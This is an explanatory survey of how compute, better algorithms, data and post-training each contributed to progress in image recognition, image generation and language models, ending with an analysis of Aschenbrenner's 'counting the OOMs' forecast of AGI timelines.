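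Vision Transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better when pretrained on a private Google collection of 303 million. The largest, with 632 million parameters, reached 88.55% on ImageNet after 2,500 core-days of pretraining on Google's AI chips. The best convolutional network had taken 12,300 core-days to reach about the same score. That comparison overstates the transformer's advantage, because the two networks also differed in their training methods. In controlled experiments, transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to perform equally well.

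Brooks was therefore right about the networks of 2019, and the built-in design still helps when data are scarce. But with enough pictures, a network can learn those patterns itself, which is consistent with Sutton's essay.

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, then measured how far scale could take the design. They trained networks with between 5 million and 2 billion parameters on between 1 million and 3 billion images, and found that the error rate on ImageNet followed this curve:

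E = a(C + d)^−b + c

E is the share of pictures the network gets wrong, and C is training compute. The constants a and b set how quickly the error falls. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and d accounts for the pictures that even a barely trained network gets right by guessing. Between these two limits, the error followed a power law over more than a hundredfold increase in compute, much like the loss of language models.

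Network size, data and compute had to grow together. The smallest network gained nothing from a larger dataset. On a test with ten labelled examples per category, a network with about 300 million parameters could not get below 27% error when trained on only 30 million images, but reached 19% with more images. Only the largest networks still improved when the dataset grew from 1 billion to 3 billion images. Larger networks also learned more from each image. The smallest had to see nearly 100 times as many images as the 300-million-parameter network to reach the same error on that test.

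The largest network set a record of 90.45% on ImageNet, about two points above the best Vision Transformer of the year before. On a version of the test with corrected labels, it led that earlier model by only 0.09 points, so there was little room left to measure progress on ImageNet. The gain was much clearer when the network had only ten labelled examples per category. It scored 84.86%, more than five points above the earlier model and about as high as the hashtag classifier had scored in 2018 with around 1,280 examples per category.

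The training images improved in quality as well as growing in number. When Zhai and colleagues switched from Google's older image collection to its newer one, without enlarging the network or training it longer, accuracy rose by about one point. Part of the apparent gain from scale therefore came from better data.

### Dividing the credit on ImageNet

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tried to estimate how much of the improvement in image recognition came from each of compute, data and better algorithms. They collected the ImageNet scores of 124 networks and estimated each one's training compute, usually from its design and the length of its training. They took at most three networks from any paper and left out later re-implementations, which might have benefited from newer software.

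They then fitted a formula for accuracy:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compute and the number of training images are expressed as multiples of what AlexNet used in 2012, so both equal 1 for AlexNet. For AlexNet the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to its actual score of about 63%. The terms with the year measure algorithmic progress, meaning how much better a network would be if researchers had trained it later with the same compute and images.

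Each year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of progress therefore had the same effect as about one and a half doublings of compute, so the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation on many random resamplings of their data, the average halving time was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Better algorithms also reduced the number of training images needed, but this effect was small and could have been zero.

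Dividing the credit is harder, because the answer depends on the order of the changes. Suppose an old network scores 60%, and more compute alone would raise that to 65%, a better algorithm alone to 68%, and both together to 80%. If compute comes first, it gets 5 points of credit and the algorithm gets 15. If the algorithm comes first, it gets 8 and compute gets 12. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages over all the orders, which here gives 8.5 points to compute and 11.5 to the algorithm. With data as a third cause, there are six orders to average.

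| Networks compared | Better algorithms | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to the largest Vision Transformer of 2020 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 to the same Vision Transformer | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, two convolutional networks | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms had mattered about as much as compute. Algorithms contributed more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. The comparisons that start from ResNet-50 (2015) and ResNeXt-101 (2016) are therefore the better guide to the years after 2018, and in them compute accounts for the largest share of the improvement.

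The estimate that the compute needed halved every nine months is very uncertain. Over the six years from 2018 to 2024, that rate would cut the compute needed about 250-fold, while a halving every 25 months would cut it only sevenfold and one every four months more than 200,000-fold. Several quite different sets of constants fitted the data almost equally well. The formula also assumes that progress was steady, and 124 networks are too few to check that assumption.

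An older method avoids the formula by measuring how much compute later networks need to match AlexNet's accuracy. OpenAI had used it to estimate that the compute needed halved every 16 months. But Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that such estimates depend heavily on the target accuracy. The halving time was nearly eight months for a target of 60% and less than one month for 88%, because an old design might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a high score, if it could reach it at all.

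The Vision Transformer also shows why no method can cleanly separate the causes. It was a worse algorithm than the convolutional network when trained on a small dataset, but a better one when trained on a large dataset. Google's researchers would have had little reason to adopt it without the pictures and chips to train it at scale. The study also covers only one test with a fixed list of categories, so its figures don't capture CLIP's main advance, which was recognising things outside any list.

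### From competing networks to removing noise

In image generation, the obstacle in 2018 was that large GANs such as BigGAN, in which two networks compete, broke down during training. In the original form of the method, the discriminator D adjusts its parameters to make this sum larger on average, and the generator G adjusts its own to make it smaller:

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

Here x is a real picture, z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from them, and D gives the probability that a picture is real. BigGAN used a variant of this contest.

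Brock and colleagues started from the previous best system and changed one thing at a time. Training on 2,048 pictures per step instead of 256 raised the Inception Score from 52.5 to 76.9. The team attributed this to larger batches covering more kinds of picture, which gives both networks better guidance. Making every layer 50% wider, which about doubled the number of parameters, raised the score to 93.0. Smaller design changes took it to about 99. Much of the remaining rise to the published 166.5 came from avoiding extreme random numbers when making pictures, which required no training compute. This makes the images more typical but less varied, and the Inception Score does not penalise a lack of variety within a category.

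The same changes made training less stable. The original system ran for a million steps, while the version with larger batches collapsed after 732,000 and the wider one after about 295,000. Restricting how the discriminator learned could prevent the collapse, but it cut the score by 45%. More compute clearly improved GANs, but unstable training limited how much they could use.

*Diffusion* replaced this contest with an ordinary prediction task. Ho, Jain and Abbeel made the method practical in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training repeats four steps:

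1. The program takes a training picture x₀ and picks a noise level t at random, from barely visible to total.
2. It mixes the picture with random noise ε: xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε. The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises.
3. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and usually a category or caption, and predicts the noise.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that the program added.

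To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. At each step, the network uses the caption to help predict the noise in the picture, and the program removes a little of that noise. After tens or hundreds of steps, a clean picture remains.

Diffusion trains more reliably than a GAN because its training targets are fixed. The program adds the noise itself, so the correct prediction is known in advance, like the next word of a text. In a GAN, each network's task changes whenever the other improves, and if one gets too far ahead, the other has nothing useful to learn from. Diffusion also trains on every picture in the collection, whereas a GAN's generator can succeed by making only the few kinds of picture that fool the discriminator. However, diffusion generates pictures more slowly because it needs many passes through the network, while a GAN needs only one.

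Once training was stable, researchers could test what more compute did. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, trained twelve diffusion models that used a transformer similar to the Vision Transformer. To save compute, they compressed each 256-by-256 image from about 197,000 numbers to about 4,100. They varied the compute by enlarging the network and by cutting the compressed image into smaller patches, which gave the network more patches to process without adding many parameters.

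The Fréchet Inception Distance measures the quality of generated pictures by comparing them with real ones as a group, and a lower score is better. After the same number of training steps, one model scored 68, while another that used about 20 times as much compute scored about 20. Compute predicted quality better than the number of parameters did, and two models of very different sizes that used similar compute scored almost the same.

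After much longer training, the best model scored 2.27, compared with 8.1 for BigGAN at the same picture size. Here too, part of the improvement came from a technique used when making pictures, called *guidance*, which runs the network with and without the requested category and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Without guidance, the same model scored 9.62.

OpenAI built its video generator Sora as a diffusion transformer. In 2024 it published sample videos that became much clearer as training compute rose to 4 and then 32 times the original amount. The samples illustrate the trend, but OpenAI gave no scores to measure it.

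Better training captions did much to help image generators follow written requests, an ability these measures do not capture. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), OpenAI reported that web captions often leave out most of what a picture shows. For DALL-E 3, it trained a separate model to write detailed descriptions, which made up 95% of the training captions. The image generator could then learn how words such as "behind" and "striped" relate to what appears in a picture.

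### Joining an image encoder to a language model

Answering questions about a picture requires recognizing what it shows, understanding the question and having enough knowledge of the world to answer. Developers found that they could get the last two abilities from an existing language model.

The usual design has three parts. An *image encoder*, often the image half of CLIP, turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers. A small network converts each list into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

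Joining a trained image encoder to a trained language model can take little computing power. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA by using a single matrix to connect CLIP's encoder to Vicuna, a language model based on Meta's LLaMA. They first trained only the matrix, on about 595,000 captioned pictures, and then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 questions, answers and descriptions. The two stages took about 14 hours on eight A100 chips, or about 110 chip-hours. Pretraining the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had taken Meta about 135,000 chip-hours, some 1,200 times as much, and training CLIP had taken about 74,000 on older chips.

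The computing power used to train GPT-4 on text also contributed to LLaVA, because GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training examples. It wrote them from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the pictures.

LLaVA was a research system and fell short of GPT-4, whose design OpenAI did not publish. But it showed how a developer with a strong language model could add vision at little extra cost. This also explains the difference between the captioning systems of 2018 and GPT-4, which could explain the joke about the phone adapter. To get the joke, a system must recognise the plug in the picture, but it can learn entirely from text that such plugs belong to old computer monitors.

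A weakness of the same design is that the language model can use only what the encoder passes on. When a detail is missing, the model can still produce a likely answer from the wording of the question. Rohrbach and colleagues had found a similar fault in the captioning systems of 2018. A larger language model is better at guessing, so it can score higher on a test without being any better at recognizing what is in the image.

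### Perception in 2026

Leading models still make mistakes on pictures that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple text and image questions. In one, models had to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. In another, they had to name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and groups of four closely related questions, they averaged 85.8%.

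Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer before answering helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This is consistent with the encoder losing detail before reasoning began, but does not prove it.

The 73% measures where the remaining mistakes are, not how often vision fails. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions in areas where users had publicly mocked AI errors, and kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in the spring of 2026. The test therefore has an unusually high share of known weak points. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months, so these weak points are also shrinking.

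Other tests from the same autumn point to the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent failures on 2,876 questions about reading text, counting, tracking objects and similar tasks, all designed so that models could not answer them from general knowledge. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. Perception accounted for 53%, failure to infer something that the picture implied but did not show for 41%, and abstract reasoning for only 5%. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so the errors look like a shared limitation rather than random slips.

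These studies classify mistakes after the fact, but *Lost in Perception* (2026) tested their cause by experiment. It gave models physics and geometry problems with diagrams, then replaced the models' readings of the diagrams with descriptions the researchers had verified. The models then solved a substantial share of the problems they had failed, so on those they could do the reasoning but had misread the diagram. They still failed others, so reading the diagrams correctly would not have been enough. Adding a diagram sometimes made models fail problems they could solve from the text alone. The experiment covered five models and none of the leading closed systems, so it cannot show how much of the remaining error in the best models of 2026 comes from misreading diagrams.

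## How much was compute and how much was better methods

Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the improvement in language models came from compute and how much from better methods, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image recognition. Two large studies attribute most of the improvement in the best models to compute, and a third finds that the most valuable new methods needed a lot of compute to work well. None of the three separately measures the effect of better training data, the compute used for experiments, or the post-training that turned GPT-3 into an assistant.

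### Effective compute

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a saving in training compute. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²² FLOP in 2020, and that by 2023 better methods could match it with a quarter of that. Each operation is now worth four of the old ones. If the developer also uses 100 times as much compute, the new model should perform as well as one trained by the 2020 methods with 400 times as much. This combined figure is called *effective compute*:

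effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain = 10²⁴ × 4 = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The effects of more chips and better methods multiply, so there is no natural way to divide the increase between them. A fourfold gain from better methods alone would have added 3 × 10²² FLOP of effective compute, and a hundredfold gain from more chips alone would have added 99 × 10²². Together they added 399 × 10²², so about three-quarters of the increase required both. Researchers often avoid this problem by counting in orders of magnitude, which can be added. The hundredfold gain is 2 orders and the fourfold gain is 0.6, so compute accounts for 77% of the total. But this works only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

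Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement that more compute can't explain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compare this estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't explain by more labour and capital and so attribute to technology. The estimate of algorithmic progress therefore includes gains from better data and any error in the compute figures.

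### An estimate from 231 models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. The team started from Chinchilla's formula and let the parameters N and training tokens D count for more each year:

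effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper compared about 90 versions of a formula for loss on models left out of the fit, then chose the constants to fit the results.

At that rate, methods became about 110 times more efficient between GPT-1 and GPT-4, while training compute rose 1.2 million-fold. In orders of magnitude, compute accounts for about 75% of the rise in effective compute, or between 61% and 84% at the ends of the interval for that rate. Its share falls to about 62% if the starting point is the largest image classifier of 2018 instead of GPT-1, because training compute rose only 2,400-fold from that model.

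Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in prediction itself, using Shapley values as Erdil and Besiroglu had done.

| Models compared | More parameters and text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Simple recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Early transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Early transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
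| Early transformer (2018) to Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Scale accounts for nearly all of the improvement after 2018 in this table because spending on compute had grown faster. The team did not find that invention had slowed down.

These figures are uncertain, partly because developers tended to adopt new methods and build larger models at the same time, which makes it hard for a statistical fit to separate the two effects. The interval for the halving time is also wide, implying a gain of anywhere from 190-fold to 17 million-fold over nine years. The team extrapolated a gain of about 22,000-fold for 2014 to 2023, but no comparison in its data shows a gain close to that size.

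Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since criticised it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the yearly gain as much as nine times smaller. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, compared with the study's threefold.

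Other estimates disagree just as much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain at 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at about 60-fold, based on the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. That approach can rest on very few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that this would imply a gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

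### Methods that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a small modern transformer, then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes combined, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlapped.

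The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, gave much larger gains.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, with the model sizes Kaplan and colleagues advised | 352-fold |
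| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes the team counted | 2.6-fold |
| All together | 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. Both help far more in large training runs than in small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from a decade of new methods could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over the same time.

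This undermines the idea of a single rate of algorithmic progress. If a developer trained ever-larger transformers for several years without changing their design, they would seem to grow about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs of the same size, but would show no progress compared with earlier transformers. Some of what Ho and colleagues counted as steady invention may therefore have come from developers using more compute to train transformers.

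The transformer also predates GPT-1. Excluding it, the gains in the table come to about tenfold, which is very small compared with the growth in compute after 2018.

The weakest part of the study is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure depends on a trend continuing for another five orders of magnitude of compute, and a small error in its slope would change the answer a lot. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as large transformers, so the study may also underestimate LSTMs. The total is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data might explain part of the difference.

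Another possible explanation, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers found methods that work best at large scale because they were planning to scale up. If compute had stayed fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods suited to small models. The experiments therefore support the claim that the methods developers chose needed a lot of compute, but can't rule out that other methods would have needed less.

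### Frontier models and small models

The third study used test scores instead of loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected results for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They fitted this formula:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

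Here y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing. The period term measures progress shared by all developers, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder covers everything specific to one model. Ten times the compute would raise a model from 50% to about 69%.

The best model in the first part of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30%, and the best in the last part was GPT-4.5, with 85%. This is a rise of 2.5 on the formula's scale. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3. The team attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80% to 90% at the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance, and nearly half were specific to the individual model.

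The frontier result relies on a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training compute, so the study used an outside estimate equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models up to September 2025 contains none above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is the upper limit for GPT-4.5, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the rise, and the negative remainder overstates the model's inefficiency. The team repeated its analysis without the models whose compute figures came from the same source as GPT-4.5's, and scale remained the main cause of progress at the frontier.

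Differences in method mattered much more among smaller models. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range could be 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom, after allowing for release date. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach an adjusted score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period.

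Some of this efficiency probably comes from compute that other developers used to train larger models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by larger models, and the usual count of training compute leaves out the training of those larger models. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI, but training it required BERT.

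Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models used while answering. When they included the models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest cause.

### Better data

Ho's and Mertens's teams could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text, and Gundlach's team did not run experiments on data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran such experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, and compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

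Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it only 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its developers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

The largest runs in the experiments used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about half of what GPT-1 took. Small models have limited capacity, so removing useless text may help them more than it would help large ones. Heavy filtering can even hurt a large model if it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. The result is good evidence that data improved a great deal, but weak evidence about how much of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from better data.

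Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data played a large role. Millidge thought progress from 2022 to 2024 came mostly from scaling up models and data, and that new algorithms began to contribute more only afterwards. Developers' spending on data is consistent with this argument. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, according to Epoch AI.

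### Compute spent on experiments

Counts of training compute normally include only the run that produced the finished model. Before that run, developers test ideas at several sizes, generate artificial training text and train models they never release. Using evidence from the stock-market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that this earlier work takes most of the research compute budget. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

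Some of the credit for better methods belongs to compute, because developers needed it to find and test them. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the balance of parameters and training text it used for Chinchilla. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer with few chips might therefore never learn which ones to keep.

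How much of the progress to attribute to compute depends on whether more researchers could have made up for fewer experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that estimates range from barely possible to quite easy.

### What post-training changed for users

GPT-3 continued text. Given a question, it might answer or add more questions, because both are common on the web. Users had to write a prompt whose most likely continuation was a good answer.

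OpenAI changed this with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which it described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The training had three stages:

1. People wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network learned to predict their rankings.
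3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model to give answers that the second network rated highly.

People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion, so for these users post-training improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

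The raters judged answers to the kind of requests OpenAI's customers sent, many of which depended more on following instructions than on rare knowledge, so their ratings don't show that the small model knew as much as the large one. When OpenAI later tested GPT-4 on exam questions, post-training left the average score about the same, which also suggests that human feedback mainly made existing abilities easier to use. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it to the public in November 2022.

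OpenAI's reasoning training for o1 did more to improve ability itself. On programming contest problems, GPT-4o ranked at the 11th percentile of human competitors and the early version of o1 at the 62nd, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same gains as reasoning training. It fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models and estimated from it that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was tenfold, although individual results ranged from no gain to a hundredfold. Reasoning training itself probably added less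 than 20% to the training compute.

Part of this gain comes from using more compute each time the model answers. Epoch AI compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude and estimated that about half the gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model reason for longer. Because it reasoned for longer, the newer Claude wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which users or developers pay for with every answer.

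Scores improved on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, but not on about a tenth of them, and there was little progress in writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. Developers can easily reward a correct answer in mathematics or programming, and benchmarks contain many questions of that kind, so a tenfold gain on tests may overstate the benefit in everyday work.

Tool use made up for other weaknesses. The model writes a search query or a short program, other software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model reads. By 2023 ChatGPT could search the web and run code it had written, so it no longer had to rely on memory for recent facts or on prediction for long sums. The measured gains from tools are often smaller than those from reasoning. With tools, OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, scored 17.7% on a very hard test covering 100 fields, just over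 3 points more than without them.

Progress sped up as these methods spread. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its combined index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The timing is consistent with reasoning training being the cause, but other changes in the same months could also explain the faster gains.

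### The case for compute

Compute grew far more than methods improved. GPT-4 used 1.2 million times as much compute as GPT-1, while methods invented after the transformer cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 10 by Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, or about 110 at Ho and colleagues' rate.

A rough calculation suggests what better methods could have achieved without more compute. In Patel and Han's experiment, the newest training text and recipe together were about 15 times as efficient as those of 2019. Applying that gain to GPT-1's compute budget gives about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP of effective compute, roughly what the larger version of BERT used in 2018 and less than a seventy-thousandth of what GPT-4 used. The calculation leaves out post-training and text written by larger models. But someone would have had to train those larger models first, and Anson Ho thinks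 human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

On this view, many of the other causes result from compute. Larger clusters let researchers find out which methods worked, made the transformer far more useful than it was in 2017, and made it possible to train models good enough to learn from feedback.

### The case for several necessary causes

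Models trained with similar amounts of compute can also differ greatly in how well they do what users want. The largest InstructGPT had the same number of parameters as GPT-3 and used nearly the same training compute, but people strongly preferred InstructGPT. GPT-4o and o1 probably differed by less than 20% in training compute, yet o1 was far better at mathematics and programming.

The same pattern appears over a longer period when compute is held fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU. Epoch AI infers from this a twofold to fivefold gain per year from better methods and data. Tadepalli cites an estimate based on a newer measure, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, in which 46% of recent growth came from better methods and the rest from compute.

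Measures of efficiency also miss much of what engineers contributed. Patel and Han argue that the main value of research on model design was to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training can become unstable or impractically slow, and chips can run out of memory. A method that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small test, but without it the large run would fail. In a statistical study, the large run's improvement then counts as a gain from compute.

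The case for compute and the case for better methods are compatible. Compute explains most of the measured difference between the best models of different years because it varied the most, but better methods were also necessary. A developer in 2018 with all the chips used to train GPT-4 would still have had to work out how to keep the training run stable, how much text to use and how to get the finished model to answer a question.

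## How the record is turned into a forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner used the growth of compute and the improvement in OpenAI's models to argue that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He called his method "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) and described it in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. A forecaster works out how much effective compute grew between two past models and how much better the later one was, then estimates when compute will have grown by the same factor again and expects an improvement of about the same size.

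### The sum

Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates to compare the training compute of GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was estimated to have used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude more. He added 1 to 2 orders of magnitude for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He likened the resulting improvement in ability to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler.

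He then extended two trends over the four years after GPT-4, each of about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year:

- Training compute: 4 × 0.5 = 2 orders of magnitude
- Algorithmic progress: 4 × 0.5 = 2 orders of magnitude
- Effective compute: 2 + 2 = 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold

Aschenbrenner's best guess was higher, at about 5 orders of magnitude, with a range of 3 to 6. The range comes from adding 2 to 3 orders for compute and 1 to 3 for algorithms. Some of the difference between 4 and 5 comes from the length of the forecast period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and his forecast ran to the end of 2027, so one order a year over those 4.8 years gives 4.8 orders. The difference matters because 4 orders would be a smaller jump than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, even at the bottom of his range for that jump, while 5 would match it.

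He left post-training out of the sum because it can't be measured in the same unit as the other two, but he thought it had a roughly similar effect. He called these gains "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obvious handicaps. On one set of tasks that required a model to act on its own, GPT-4 scored 5% after pretraining alone, 20% as OpenAI released it, and nearly 40% a year later with better post-training and tools.

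The largest handicap he saw was that models could think for only a few hundred tokens before becoming incoherent. In the board game Hex, a researcher had found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, letting them think for millions of tokens instead of hundreds would be worth about three orders of magnitude of training compute. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 three months after the essay appeared. He had predicted well where the next gains would come from, but his estimate of their size rested only on the analogy with Hex.

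The forecast date is sensitive to the growth rates. The table repeats the sum with slower growth, counting from GPT-4's release.

| Orders of magnitude a year from compute | From algorithms | Total after four years | Time to reach 5 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 (10,000-fold) | 5 years (2028) |
| 0.3 (doubling every year) | 0.5 | 3.2 (1,600-fold) | 6.2 years (2029) |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 (100-fold) | 10 years (2033) |
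| 0 | 0.5 | 2 (100-fold) | 10 years (2033) |

If compute only doubled every year, the jump would come just over a year later. The third row shows a greater risk to the forecast. Algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, so slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

### What the sum takes for granted

The forecast depends on both inputs continuing to grow. Aschenbrenner conceded that developers were running out of web text and that progress could stall, although he expected them to find a way around the shortage. He also argued that this decade's growth could not be repeated, because spending cannot keep multiplying once a single cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars. He therefore thought AGI would probably arrive within the decade, but that if it did not, it might be a long way off.

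The method also works only if each tenfold increase in effective compute brings an equally large improvement. Whether it does depends on how improvement is measured. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, increasing compute by five orders of magnitude cuts a model's loss by 44%, and five more cut the remaining loss by another 44%. Measured against the starting loss, the first increase removes 44 percentage points and the second only 25. But the smaller, later fall might matter more to users, since it may come from learning to reason instead of learning to spell, and nobody has a unit of ability that would settle which improvement is larger.

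Finally, the forecast extends the comparison with humans past school age. Exam results are a poor guide to how well a model would do a job, and researchers and engineers also have to choose which problems to work on. So even if a model improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-2, a forecaster could not tell from the comparison which jobs it could do.

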